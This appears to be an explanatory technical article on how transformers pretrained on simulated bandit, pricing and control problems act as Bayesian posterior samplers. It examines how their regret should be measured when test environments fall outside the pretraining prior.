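# How pretrained decision-making models perform when the test environment differs from their training prior

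## What is a pretrained decision-making model, and why does its training distribution act as a prior?

A pretrained decision-making model is a neural network, usually a transformer, that takes a record of past actions and outcomes as input and outputs the next action. Its developers train it on many simulated problems and then use it on a new one without changing its weights. It adapts to the new problem only through its input, as the record grows with each action. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Hand-designed learning algorithms, by contrast, start each problem from scratch and update parameters or running statistics as data come in.

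Developers choose the probability distribution from which the simulated problems are drawn. In theory, a network that fits its training data perfectly gives the same outputs as a Bayesian calculation that uses this distribution as its prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to the possible problems before any data from the current one is observed. The choice of training problems therefore influences the network's early decisions in every new problem, and it can rule out some possibilities altogether.

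### Environments, histories and regret

An environment (or task) is one decision problem with fixed parameters that the decision-maker does not know. The simplest kind is the multi-armed bandit. In each of a number of rounds, the decision-maker chooses one of several actions, or "arms", and each arm gives a random reward around its own average. The running example is a five-armed bandit from *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). Each arm's average is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and each reward is that average plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. One environment is one list of five averages, such as 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6.

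The history is everything the decision-maker has seen so far in one environment. In a bandit it is the list of arms and rewards,

$$H_t = (a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}).$$

A fixed rule that maps histories to actions counts as a learning algorithm, because its behaviour can improve as the history grows. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses "algorithm" in this sense. When the rule is a trained network with frozen weights, it is a pretrained policy.

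Regret is the usual score. It adds up, over $T$ rounds, the gap between the best arm's average $\mu^*$ and the average of the arm the rule actually took:

$$\text{Regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})\right].$$

In the environment above, a rule that always takes the fifth arm loses 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 per round, or 150 over 500 rounds. Random play loses about 167 over 500 rounds in a typical environment of this kind, because the best of five uniform averages is 5/6 in expectation and a random arm's average is 1/2.

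In a bandit problem, an action does not change what is available later. In a Markov decision process, the decision-maker is in some state, the action affects both the reward and the next state, and an episode ends after a fixed number of steps. One of Lee and colleagues' test problems is a dark 10 × 10 room with a goal at an unknown square, where each goal location is a separate environment. Pricing and inventory problems fall between bandits and Markov decision processes because they include changing side information, such as market conditions, but actions do not affect what information comes next. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies this intermediate class, which includes bandits as a special case.

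### How supervised pretraining works

DPT turns decision-making into a prediction exercise. For the five-armed bandit the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw an environment from the pretraining prior, the distribution of training environments. Here that means five fresh averages.
2. Generate a history in it, using some rule for picking arms. Lee and colleagues drew random frequencies for the five arms and then mixed in extra weight on one random arm, so that some histories are balanced and others consist almost wholly of a single arm. Histories run up to 500 rounds.
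3. Label the history with the optimal action. The simulator knows the five averages, so the label is just the arm with the highest one. The network never sees the averages themselves.
4. Train the network to predict the label from every initial stretch of the history. The loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(a^*)$, where $p(a^*)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the optimal arm.
5. Freeze the weights and put the network in a new environment.

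Lee and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style transformer (four layers, embedding size 32) this way on 100,000 samples. At test time, the network can be used online or offline. Online, it starts with an empty history and repeatedly samples an arm from its output distribution, receives a reward, and appends both to the history. Offline, it receives a fixed history that someone else has collected and chooses the arm to which it assigns the highest probability.

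The network is trained only to predict the best arm, and the loss contains no reward or exploration bonus. The training labels require knowledge that nobody has at test time. In the problems that Wang and colleagues study, a simulator with known parameters can supply them by computing the optimal action directly or with little effort. For harder control problems, Lee and colleagues also tried labels from a separately trained reinforcement-learning agent, and performance fell only slightly.

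Algorithm distillation (Laskin and colleagues) uses a different training label from DPT. The network learns to predict the next action that an existing learning algorithm took in its own training record, so it imitates a way of learning, whereas DPT predicts the optimal action. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) puts both methods in one framework, in which an "expert" supplies the labels. The expert has access only to the history so far in algorithm distillation, and to the environment itself in DPT. In both cases the network learns to imitate the expert's average behaviour given the history, and for DPT this average depends on the prior.

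### The Bayes-optimal predictor

Many different environments can produce the same history. For example, after three pulls of arm 1 with middling rewards, the best arm might be any of the five. The training set therefore contains cases with identical or nearly identical inputs but conflicting labels, and the network has to give one output for all of them. Its best output minimises the average loss across those cases, with each environment weighted by how often it occurs together with that history.

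Write $\gamma$ for an environment, $P(\gamma)$ for the pretraining prior, $a^*(\gamma)$ for the environment's optimal action and $\ell$ for the loss. The best output for a history $H$ is

$$\hat{a}(H) = \arg\min_{a} \int \ell\big(a, a^*(\gamma)\big)\, P(\gamma \mid H)\, d\gamma, \qquad P(\gamma \mid H) \propto P(\gamma)\, P(H \mid \gamma).$$

The right-hand expression is Bayes' rule, and the quantity under the integral is the posterior expected loss. $P(\gamma)$ is in the formula because it is how often each environment appeared in training; nobody programs a prior into the network. In the running example, all five arms are equally likely to be best, so the ideal first output, when the history is empty, is 20% on each arm. If the developers instead trained the same network with the same loss on environments in which arm 1 is best four times out of five, the ideal first output would be 80%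 on arm 1.

This function $\hat{a}$ is the Bayes-optimal predictor. Wang and colleagues show that it minimises the expected training loss whichever rule generated the histories, because it is the best prediction for each history separately. If the rule depends only on past data, its action probabilities also do not affect the posterior. $P(H \mid \gamma)$ is a product of action terms and reward terms, and the action terms cancel because they are the same for every environment.

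What the predictor looks like depends on the loss. Wang and colleagues work out three cases.

With cross-entropy and a finite set of arms, the network outputs a list of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. Let $q_j$ be the posterior probability that arm $j$ is the best one. The posterior expected loss is then $-\sum_j q_j \log p_j$. Minimising it subject to the $p_j$ summing to one requires $q_j / p_j to be the same for every arm, so $p_j = q_j$, since both sets of probabilities sum to one. The ideal network therefore chooses each arm with the posterior probability that it is best. This is posterior sampling, called Thompson sampling in bandits.

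Squared loss suits continuous actions such as prices. The derivative of $\mathbb{E}[(a - a^*)^2 \mid H]$ is zero at $a = \mathbb{E}[a^* \mid H]$, so the ideal output is the posterior mean of the optimal action. With absolute loss, $|a - a^*|$, the derivative of the expected loss is the posterior probability that $a^*$ lies below $a$ minus the probability that it lies above. These probabilities are equal at the posterior median, so the median is the ideal output.

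### A posterior update with two environments

A smaller version of the running example has a prior of two equally likely environments. In environment A, arm 1 averages 0.8 and arm 2 averages 0.5. Environment B swaps these two averages. The other three arms average 0.2 in both environments. The noise still has standard deviation 0.3.

Suppose the first pull is arm 1 and the reward is 0.8. That is right at the average under A and one standard deviation too high under B. The ratio of the two Gaussian densities is

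$$\exp\left(\frac{(0.8-0.5)^2}{2 \cdot 0.3^2}\right) = e^{0.5} \approx 1.65,$$

so the odds of A against B go from 1 to 1.65, and the probability of A rises from 50% to 62%. A few more pulls:

| Pull | Reward | Odds of A against B multiply by | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0.50 |
| arm 1 | 0.8 | 1.65 | 0.62 |
| arm 2 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.73 |
| arm 3 | any | 1 | 0.73 |
| arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

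An ideal network trained with cross-entropy would assign arm 1 the probability in the last column and arm 2 the remaining probability. Pulls of arm 3 give no information about which environment the network is in, because that arm's reward distribution is the same in both.

If A makes up only one in ten of the training environments, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the same first two pulls raise its probability to 23%, compared with 73% under the even prior. It now takes five pulls that each favour A by a factor of 1.65 to make A the more probable environment, rather than the one pull that was enough with the even prior. If A never occurred in training, its prior weight is zero and no number of pulls will raise it.

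In a pricing example from Wang and colleagues, the three losses lead to different prices. Average demand at price $a$ is either $2 - a$, for which the best price is 1, or $0.8 - 0.2a$, for which the best price is 2. Suppose the posterior gives the first demand curve a probability of 62%. A network restricted to those two prices and trained with cross-entropy would charge 1 with probability 0.62 and 2 otherwise. Squared loss leads to a price of 1.38, which is not optimal under either curve, and absolute loss leads to a price of 1.

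### What the equivalence with posterior sampling requires

Posterior sampling is a hand-built algorithm that keeps an explicit posterior over environments. It draws one environment from the posterior, acts optimally for that environment, and updates the posterior with the result. In a bandit, it chooses arm $j$ with the posterior probability that arm $j$ is best. This is the $q_j$ above, so an ideal DPT chooses each arm with the same probability. Lee and colleagues prove the more general result that, in Markov decision processes, DPT and posterior sampling with the pretraining prior produce the same distribution over sequences of states and actions when given the same data.

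The proof relies on the assumption that the network fits the training distribution exactly, so that for every possible history its output equals the true conditional distribution of the optimal action. Lee and colleagues motivate this with a standard result on maximum likelihood. If the true conditional distribution is among the $|F|$ functions that the network can represent, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the average squared error after $N$ samples is at most $8 \log(|F|/\delta)/N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. This result supports a weaker claim than the assumption, because it bounds an average over training histories, while the theorem requires accuracy on every history, including ones that training produced rarely or never.

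The proof also requires the training histories to be "compliant", meaning that whatever picked the actions in them used only the data seen so far. Random play and Thompson sampling both qualify. Histories from a demonstrator who knows the best arm in advance are not compliant, because how often an arm appears is then evidence about which arm is best, and the network will learn to use it. Lee and colleagues saw this in an experiment. When they trained a model on histories with extra pulls of the optimal arm, its offline behavior was closer than the standard model's to a cautious rule that avoids rarely tried arms. Compliant ways of collecting data that cover the same histories all lead to the same ideal network.

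In a Markov decision process, posterior sampling draws one environment per episode and acts on it until the episode ends. A network that samples afresh at each step could move towards one possible goal and then, a step later, towards another. For their theorem, Lee and colleagues therefore also give the network the states and actions of the current episode. They leave this input out in their experiments and describe the omission as a convenient approximation.

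*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the pretrained model as implicitly forming a posterior over environments, sampling one, and following that environment's optimal policy. This is a good way to predict what an ideal model will do, but the equivalence theorem is only about the distribution of actions, and a network could satisfy it without representing environments internally. Real networks may not satisfy it. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) reject exact posterior sampling for the DPT models they trained on three types of bandit.

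### Predicting the best action and maximising reward

"Bayes-optimal" here means that the function $\hat{a}$ gives the best prediction of the optimal action. The predicted action is not necessarily the best one to take under uncertainty.

For example, a bandit might have three arms and two equally likely environments. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, arm 2 does the reverse, and arm 3 gives 0.9 in both. If there is almost no noise, one pull of arm 1 or arm 2 reveals the environment. Arm 3 is never the optimal arm, so the Bayes-optimal predictor gives it probability zero and splits evenly between arms 1 and 2. Its expected regret is 0.5 on the first pull and zero after that, while always pulling arm 3 gives a regret of 0.1 per round.

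Over 500 rounds, the predictor has a regret of 0.5, compared with 50 for the safe arm, but the safe arm has lower regret over fewer than five rounds. A policy that maximised total reward would have to take the number of remaining rounds into account. The formula for $\hat{a}$ doesn't include that number, so the network gets the same label for the same environment whether one round is left or 500.

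The pricing example has the same gap even for a single sale. With a 62% probability on the first demand curve, the price with the highest expected revenue is about 1.11, well below 1.38, the price that minimizes expected squared loss. The two differ because a given pricing error loses five times as much revenue under the first curve as under the second, while squared loss weights the errors equally.

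Still, prediction loss and regret are connected. Wang and colleagues prove that with a suitable loss, regret is at most a constant times the prediction loss on the histories that the policy itself generates. For bandits the argument fits on one line. If $\Delta_j$ is the gap between the best arm and arm $j$, and $p^*$ is the probability on the best arm, the expected regret of one round is

$$\sum_j p_j \Delta_j \le \Delta_{\max}(1 - p^*) \le -\Delta_{\max} \log p^*.$$

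A network that predicts the best arm almost perfectly must therefore have low regret. The bound is much less informative early on, when the posterior is wide and even the ideal predictor has substantial loss. In the three-armed example, the safe arm has regret of 0.1 and infinite cross-entropy loss.

RL², an earlier method that Laskin and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both use as a comparison, trains directly on reward. It trains a network to maximise its return over several consecutive episodes, so the objective rewards exploration that improves later returns. RL² has to interact with the training environments while it learns, whereas DPT and algorithm distillation can learn from stored records. Supervised pretraining is an ordinary prediction problem, but it doesn't optimise reward directly. Posterior sampling usually makes up for much of this by trying uncertain arms at random, but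 Wang and colleagues construct problems with continuous actions in which the best possible predictor never collects the information it needs to find the optimal action.

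## When does a test environment lie outside the prior, and how is the effect measured?

So far, the test environment has come from the same distribution as the training environments. Papers that go beyond this setting usually report results on "unseen" or "out-of-distribution" environments. Each term covers situations that affect a policy with frozen weights very differently.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

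Let $P$ denote the pretraining prior and $Q$ the distribution of test environments. In the mildest case, the test environment is a new draw from the prior, so $Q$ equals $P$. In the running example, the simulator generates five new averages between 0 and 1. That list never occurred in training, but the prior is correct for it.

A prior shift inside the support changes how often environments occur, but every test environment is still possible under $P$. Suppose all five test averages lie between 0.8 and 1. Only about one training environment in 3,000 has all five averages in that range, or about 30 in 100,000 samples.

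An environment lies outside the support if $P$ assigns zero probability to some neighborhood of it. One example is a bandit with an arm whose mean reward is 1.4. Another is a bandit with a noise standard deviation of 0.6, because every training environment had 0.3.

A single environment can lie inside or outside the support of the pretraining prior $P$, whereas prior shift is a difference between $P$ and the test distribution $Q$. One list of averages, such as 0.85, 0.82, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.99, is therefore not enough to tell whether $Q$ differs from $P$. Some environments in $Q$ can also lie inside the support while others lie outside it.

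Because training is finite, a type of environment can be within the support of the prior $P$ but missing from the training data. If a type has a probability of one in ten million under $P$, a run with 100,000 training environments has a 99% chance of containing none of that type. The exact Bayes-optimal predictor would still handle it correctly, but a network trained without examples of it may be no more reliable there than outside the support.

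Published papers do not follow these distinctions. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) trains a quadrotor policy on a few basic polynomial tasks, chosen with equal probability, and counts all weighted averages of those tasks as in-distribution. But this prior gives no probability to blends of the basic tasks, so tests on those blends are strictly outside its support.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the opposite worry, that tests on held-out goals may show only interpolation. If the training goals occupy the black squares of a chessboard, an agent may reach a goal on a white square by blending what it learned for the neighbouring squares. The dark room of Lee and colleagues holds out goals in a similar way, with 80 of the 100 squares as training goals and the other 20 reserved for testing. A held-out goal is an ordinary new draw if the prior is uniform over all 100 squares,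 but it has probability zero if the prior is the distribution the network actually trained on. In the second case, a network that fit the training data perfectly would rule out the held-out goals. Success on them must then come from how the network generalises between goals, since Bayes' rule with the 80-goal prior cannot produce it.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses a harsher test. Goals and obstacles cluster near the centre of a grid in training and near the edge in testing, where the chance of an obstacle grows exponentially with its distance from the centre. If the training rule reverses these weights, every layout has a nonzero probability in training, so the test layouts lie within the prior's support even though the shift is severe. With a limited number of training layouts, however, the network may never have been trained on anything similar.

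*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a bandit test whose optimal arms are opposite to those in pretraining, and argues that improvement there cannot come from memorised tasks. This is a fair argument against memorisation, but the test lies outside the prior's support only if none of the training bandits had those arms as the best ones.

### Different with probability 1

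Wang and colleagues point out that their prior has infinite support, so the test environment differs from every training environment "with probability 1". They call this a "fair and possibly more challenging setup".

Under a continuous prior, any single environment has probability zero. The training set contains finitely many environments, so their total probability is also zero, and a new draw almost surely matches none of them. Infinite support alone would not guarantee this. For example, if a prior gives environment number $k$ a probability of $2^{-k}$ for every positive integer $k$, two draws from it coincide a third of the time. Wang and colleagues use continuous priors, so their conclusion holds.

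However, it concerns only exact equality. In the five-armed example, the nearest of 100,000 training environments is typically at a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 from a new draw, or roughly 0.03 per arm. With noise of 0.3, it takes around 200 pulls on average to shift the odds between two such environments by a factor of 2.7. For most of a 500-round run, the new environment is therefore hard to distinguish from one the network trained on.

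The claim about difficulty is more plausible in higher dimensions. Wang and colleagues' main bandit has 20 arms, with mean rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution. The mean vectors of two randomly drawn bandits are about 6.3 apart, and even the nearest of a million draws is typically about 2.5 from a new one. A network that does well on new draws has generalized from its training sample to the population, as an image classifier does when it labels new photographs from the same source. But its prior is exactly right, so the result doesn't show how it would perform with a wrong one.

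The same paper also reports tests on a fixed pool of 4, 16 or 100 environments that is also used for training. Both this design and the other one, which never repeats an environment, are fully in distribution.

### What can change between training and test

Lee and colleagues name three sources of mismatch: the environments, the states in which the model has to act, and the histories in its input. Only a mismatch in environments concerns the prior. States and histories can differ from training even when $Q$ equals $P$, because the model's own actions determine which states it reaches and what its history contains.

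Almost anything in the environment can change. The table classifies some typical changes to the five-armed bandit, a pricing problem or the dark room.

| What changes | Example | Relation to the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average rewards | All averages near 0.9 | Shift inside the support |
| Average rewards | One arm averages 1.4 | Outside the support |
| Noise level | 0.6, after training only at 0.3 | Outside the support |
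| Reward family | Win-or-lose rewards in place of Gaussian ones | Outside the support |
| Structure | Curved demand, after training only on linear demand | Outside the support |
| Horizon | 1,000 rounds, after training on up to 500 | Same environment, longer history |
| Dynamics | The "up" action moves the agent left | Outside, if all training rooms had the usual dynamics |
| State or action space | Eight arms in place of five | Outside, and a network with five outputs cannot represent the choice |

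Most of these classifications depend on the particular prior. In Wang and colleagues' pricing problem, the demand noise always has variance 0.2, so any other value is outside the support. In their inventory problem, the upper limit of the noise is random, between 1 and 10, so a test with a limit of 5 is inside. In their 20-armed bandit, the arms' average rewards are normally distributed, so any set of averages is inside the support, although a large enough change gives sets that practically never occurred in training.

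The same applies to the structure of the demand function. When Wang and colleagues train on an even mixture of linear and squared demand and test on squared demand alone, the density ratio is only 2.

A structured test can also lie inside the prior's support and still be as far from the prior as possible. One example is a set of five-armed bandits in which arms 1 and 2 always have the same average reward. Each of these environments is in the support of the uniform prior, because training includes environments arbitrarily close to it. But the prior probability of an exact tie is zero, so the density ratio is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. Being inside the support is therefore not enough for the guarantees that use these measures.

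A longer horizon changes the input but not the environment. When Wang and colleagues test a network on 200 rounds after training it on 100, they give it only the most recent rounds. This keeps the input within the training length, but the policy no longer has access to evidence from earlier rounds.

A model can be tested on a different state or action space only if the environments share a common format. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Minigrid, a collection of small grid-world puzzles that share a symbolic observation format. It reports results separately for 20 unseen tasks within each familiar puzzle type and for four unseen types. The tasks within familiar types are close to new draws from the training prior, while the unseen types change the structure of the problem.

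### Possible environments and possible histories

An environment can be impossible under the prior even though every history it produces is possible. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so an environment with averages between 0 and 1 can produce any finite list of rewards. Suppose an arm's true average is 1.4. The closest average in the support is 1, and in a typical run each pull of the arm multiplies the likelihood of that average, relative to the true one, by about 0.41. After ten pulls, the history is about 7,000 times less likely under the closest environment in the support than under the true one. The posterior is still defined, because Bayes' rule compares environments in the support only with each other.

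When rewards are bounded or noiseless, a single observation can rule out every environment in the prior. For a finite pool of inventory environments, Wang and colleagues' exact posterior gives zero weight to any environment that could not have produced the observed demands. If a demand exceeds what every environment in the pool can produce, all the weights are zero and the formula becomes 0/0. In the dark room, a reward at a held-out goal has the same effect on the prior over 80 goals.

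*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) adopts the convention that the posterior after such histories may be any distribution, for example the original prior. A trained network has no such convention and still outputs an action, but the theory of the Bayes-optimal predictor no longer determines what that action should be.

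Conversely, an environment can be inside the prior while the history is unlike any in training, for instance when the policy pulls one arm 400 times in a row and no training history contains such a run. Bayes' rule still gives a definite posterior, but the network's approximation to it may be poor.

### Scores for a policy

Cumulative regret counts every round, so it includes the reward lost while learning. Suppose a wrong prior makes a policy pull an arm that is 0.3 worse than the best one for 60 extra rounds before it switches for good. Its regret rises by 18, even though it ends up choosing the best arm.

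The suboptimality of the final choice, $\mu^* - \mu_{\hat a}$, suits a policy that makes one decision from a fixed history. Lee and colleagues use it for their offline tests and use cumulative regret for their online tests. Early losses matter most when the horizon is short. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new reader leaves. A prior that gives the truth some small probability may be enough in the long run, but such a site makes too few recommendations to benefit much.

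Wang and colleagues also plot the distance between the chosen action and the optimal one, but this distance does not measure lost reward. In the earlier pricing example, the same pricing error costs five times as much revenue under one demand curve as under the other.

Some policies also decide when to stop. Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, train a model to query an unknown system and then recommend an answer. The aim is to use as few queries as possible on average,

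$$\min \; \mathbb{E}[\tau] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{loss of the recommendation} \le \epsilon) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\tau$ is the stopping time, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ is the tolerated failure rate. Success rate and stopping time have to appear together. A model that trained with little noise may stop too early in a noisier environment, and its stopping time will then look excellent while its success rate falls.

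In one test, Russo and colleagues search for the highest copper concentration in geographic regions that they held out of training. They describe this as transfer under genuine distribution shift, but the strength of that claim depends on how they split the regions. If they split them randomly, the held-out regions are new draws from the same population as the training regions, however different their maps look.

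In control tasks, the usual score is the return, or total reward per episode, on held-out tasks. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports both the return in the last episode and curves over time. The last-episode return measures how well the policy performs in the end, but not how many episodes it needed to get there. The attainable return also depends on the task. In the dark room, an agent collects reward only at the goal, so a goal far from the starting square allows less reward than a near one. For its Minigrid curves, the paper gives a rough reference for the attainable return by training PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, separately on each test task.

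### The cost of the wrong prior

High regret can come from a wrong prior, but also from a hard environment or a badly trained network. Isolating the prior requires a comparison. Let $R(Q, \pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over $T$ rounds when the environments come from $Q$. Let $\pi_P$ be the policy that some method produces with prior $P$, and $\pi_Q$ the policy that the same method produces with prior $Q$. The cost of the wrong prior is

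$$\text{Cost}(P; Q) = R(Q, \pi_Q) - R(Q, \pi_P).$$

Simchowitz and colleagues study this difference for Thompson sampling and related algorithms. It splits the observed regret, averaged over test environments, into two parts:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi_P; Q) = \text{Regret}(\pi_Q; Q) + \text{Cost}(P; Q).$$

Part of the performance gap remains even when the prior is right, because the policy still has to find out which environment it is in. Separating this part from the loss caused by a mismatched prior requires a reference policy that has the test prior.

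In the two-environment bandit from the previous section, choosing the wrong one of the two good arms adds 0.3 to the regret. Suppose 90% of test environments are A, but only 10% of training environments were. If posterior sampling starts with probability $p$ on A, its expected first-round regret is $0.3\,[0.9(1-p) + 0.1p]$.

| Policy | Starting probability of A | First-round regret |
|---|---|---|
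| Posterior sampling with the test prior | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Posterior sampling with the training prior | 0.1 | 0.246 |
| Random choice among the five arms | – | 0.420 |

The wrong prior accounts for 0.192 of the regret in that round, more than three quarters of the total. The policy with the wrong prior still does much better than random choice, because it correctly avoids arms 3, 4 and 5.

The loss in reward from a wrong prior can also be negative. In the earlier example with a safe arm, Thompson sampling with the correct prior earns 0.5 in expectation in the first round, while a wrong prior that makes the safe arm look best earns 0.9. Simchowitz and colleagues bound the absolute difference, so their result covers both gains and losses. The loss could never be negative if the reference were the policy with the highest possible total reward under $Q$, but that policy can be computed only for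 small problems.

For a pretrained network, the cleanest comparison is with a second network that has the same architecture, loss and training budget but is pretrained on $Q$. In a simulation study, this requires one more training run. In real use, such a network is rarely available, because anyone who knew $Q$ would have trained on it.

The exact posterior takes less computation when the pool of environments is small. But in a bandit test with four possible environments, Wang and colleagues' transformer had lower regret than exact posterior sampling with the correct prior. Comparing a network pretrained on $P$ with an exact rule that uses prior $Q$ would therefore mix the effect of the prior with the effect of replacing the network with a formula.

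### What a cold-start comparison leaves open

Most experiments instead compare the pretrained policy with cold-start algorithms in the shifted environment. This comparison shows which of the methods to use there. If the pretrained policy does worse, its training has done more harm than good relative to that competitor. The wrong prior may still have greatly reduced its performance even when it does better, as in the table above.

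The margin also depends on the competitor. In Wang and colleagues' tests with squared demand, the cold-start algorithms assume linear demand, while the transformer was trained on both linear and squared demand. The test violates only the competitors' assumptions, so the transformer's win provides little evidence about whether it is robust to a wrong prior.

The comparison also depends on how the baselines are implemented. Wang and colleagues give the exploration bonus for their upper-confidence-bound algorithm as $\sqrt{2 \log T} / \min\{1, n_a\}$, where $n_a$ is the number of times arm $a$ has been pulled. As printed, this bonus is the same for every arm after its first pull, so the algorithm follows the highest observed average. The textbook bonus shrinks as an arm accumulates pulls. The formula may be a misprint, but if the code matches it, this baseline is much weaker than the standard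 algorithm. Several of their other baselines use the true noise variance in their estimates, which the transformer has to infer or take from its prior.

### When the shift also changes the difficulty

Studies often vary the noise level because a single number sets it. Wang and colleagues pretrain a pricing model at noise variance 0.2 and test it at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Lee and colleagues plot regret after 500 rounds against the noise level.

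More noise makes the problem harder for every policy. In the two-environment bandit, a pull of arm 1 or arm 2 shifts the log-odds towards the true environment by $0.3^2 / (2\sigma^2)$ on average, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This shift is 0.5 at $\sigma = 0.3$ and 0.125 at $\sigma = 0.6$, so even a policy trained at the higher noise level needs four times as many pulls there to be equally sure. A policy trained at 0.3 and tested at 0.6 is also overconfident in each reward, because its ideal posterior gives the reward four times the correct weight. The rise in regret combines both effects. When the test noise is lower than the training noise, the two effects work in opposite directions, and regret can fall even though the prior is wrong.

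Wang and colleagues recognise difficulty as a confound. They attribute part of the variation in regret to it and note that the cold-start algorithms fluctuate in a similar way. This supports a role for difficulty but doesn't show how much of the variation is due to the prior. A crossed design would show this by training one model at each noise level and testing every model at every level. Difficulty is the same for all models at any one test level, so the gap in regret between the model trained at that level and the others measures the effect of the wrong prior.

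Changing the average rewards causes the same problem. If all averages lie between 0 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1, a typical mistake loses half as much reward, but finding the best arm takes about four times as many pulls. Raw regret is therefore not comparable across the two tests. For pricing problems of different sizes, Wang and colleagues report the percentage improvement in reward over the best cold-start algorithm. This removes differences of scale, but the percentage also changes when that algorithm performs better or worse on the new problem.

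Some shifts don't change how difficult the problem is. If arm 1 is best in four out of five training environments and arm 2 is best in four out of five test environments, with everything else the same, the two problems differ only in their labels. A policy with the right prior for each problem has the same expected regret in both, so any increase in the pretrained policy's expected regret is due to its mismatched prior.

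### Averages, worst cases and distance

An average over test environments can hide rare failures. If a policy fails completely in 1% of environments, with a regret of 150 in each over 500 rounds, these failures add only 1.5 to the average regret. A test set of 200 environments, the number Lee and colleagues use for bandits, has a 13% chance of containing none of these environments. The standard error does not reveal the problem either, since it describes the uncertainty of the mean and not the spread between environments. Quantiles or a plot of individual regrets would be more informative.

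Russo and colleagues' success probability is an average over the training prior, so it may not hold when the test distribution $Q$ differs from that prior. A model could meet a 90% target by always succeeding in 90% of environments and always failing in the rest. If $Q$ contained only environments where it fails, its success rate would be zero. A guarantee for each environment separately would still hold under any shift within the prior's support, but it is a stricter requirement and usually takes more queries. Experiments can search for bad environments, but they cannot establish the worst case over infinitely many environments by sampling.

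A single shifted test also can't show whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point. That requires a series of tests at increasing distance from the prior, with the performance lost because of the wrong prior plotted against distance. Total variation distance reaches its maximum as soon as two distributions no longer overlap, so if the prior covers neither range, it is the same for test averages between 1 and 2 as for averages between 10 and 11. When only one parameter changes, the parameter itself is often a better scale.

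In the running example, one could draw the arms' test averages uniformly between $s$ and $1 + s$ and raise $s$ from zero. Adding the same constant to every arm changes neither the gaps nor the noise, so a policy with the right prior for each $s$ has the same regret throughout, and any increase in the pretrained policy's regret is due to its wrong prior. The share of test environments that remain inside the support is $(1-s)^5$, which falls to 59% at $s = 0.1$ and 3% at $s = 0.5$. Plotting regret against $s$ would therefore also show whether regret changes in any distinctive way as test environments leave the support.

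## How well do these models act in new environments drawn from the training prior?

When test environments are drawn from the pretraining prior, none of the regret can come from a wrong prior. The two main sets of experiments, by Lee and colleagues (2023) and Wang and colleagues (2024), are early and small, with networks of 4 to 12 layers and problems with at most 20 arms or a few dozen unknown parameters.

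### Four problems with continuous priors

Wang and colleagues pretrained 12-layer transformers for four problems and compared them with cold-start algorithms over 100 rounds.

| Problem | What differs between environments | Training loss | Cold-start baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with 20 arms | Each arm's average, from a standard normal distribution | Cross-entropy | Upper confidence bound, Thompson sampling |
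| Linear bandit in two dimensions | The direction of a hidden unit vector | Absolute | Linear versions of the same two |
| Pricing with six market features | Twelve demand coefficients | Squared | Least squares with and without price experiments, Thompson sampling |
| Inventory with four market features | Demand coefficients, noise range, cost of leftover stock | Absolute | Quantile regression, an online gradient method |

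In the linear bandit, an action is any point in the unit disc, and its average reward is its inner product with the hidden vector. In the inventory (or "newsvendor") problem, a seller chooses a stock level before knowing demand and pays for leftover units and missed sales.

On all four problems, the transformer had lower regret at round 100 than every baseline, averaged over 100 runs. In another pricing test with 4, 10 or 20 market features, its lead over the best baseline grew with the number of features and the number of transformer layers. The demand model has two coefficients per feature, so with 20 features a cold-start algorithm has to estimate 40 numbers from 100 sales. When Wang and colleagues replaced the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of sequence network, regret increased.

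They attribute the transformer's lead to its prior knowledge from pretraining and to the fact that it plays more greedily than algorithms designed to perform well over very long horizons.

The 20-armed bandit shows how these two reasons are connected. Suppose a policy has found an arm that averages 1.67. Under the prior, an untried arm has about a 5% chance of being better. Even if a single pull revealed the untried arm's average exactly, it would give up 1.67 in expected reward and gain only about 0.02 for each remaining round. With fewer than about 85 rounds left, it is better to stop exploring. A cold-start algorithm can't make this calculation because it has no prior for the untried arms. It usually tries all 20 arms once, which gives up about 37 in reward in a typical environment. So greedy play over a short horizon works well here largely because the policy has learned the prior.

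Weak baselines may explain part of the transformer's lead in the bandit problem. The upper-confidence-bound rule has an odd exploration bonus. If the code follows the printed formula, Thompson sampling adds noise with variance $\sqrt{2 \log 100} \approx 3.0$ to each arm's estimate, no matter how often it has pulled that arm. With this much noise, even a rule that knew all 20 arms' averages would lose about 0.94 per round, half the loss from random play.

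### Is it prior knowledge or a better decision rule?

Wang and colleagues also compared the transformer with the posterior rules it should ideally reproduce, using the fixed pools of 4, 16 or 100 environments. Both did much better than the cold-start baselines. This supports the idea that prior knowledge contributes to the transformer's advantage, because the pool of environments is the main information that the posterior rules use and the baselines lack.

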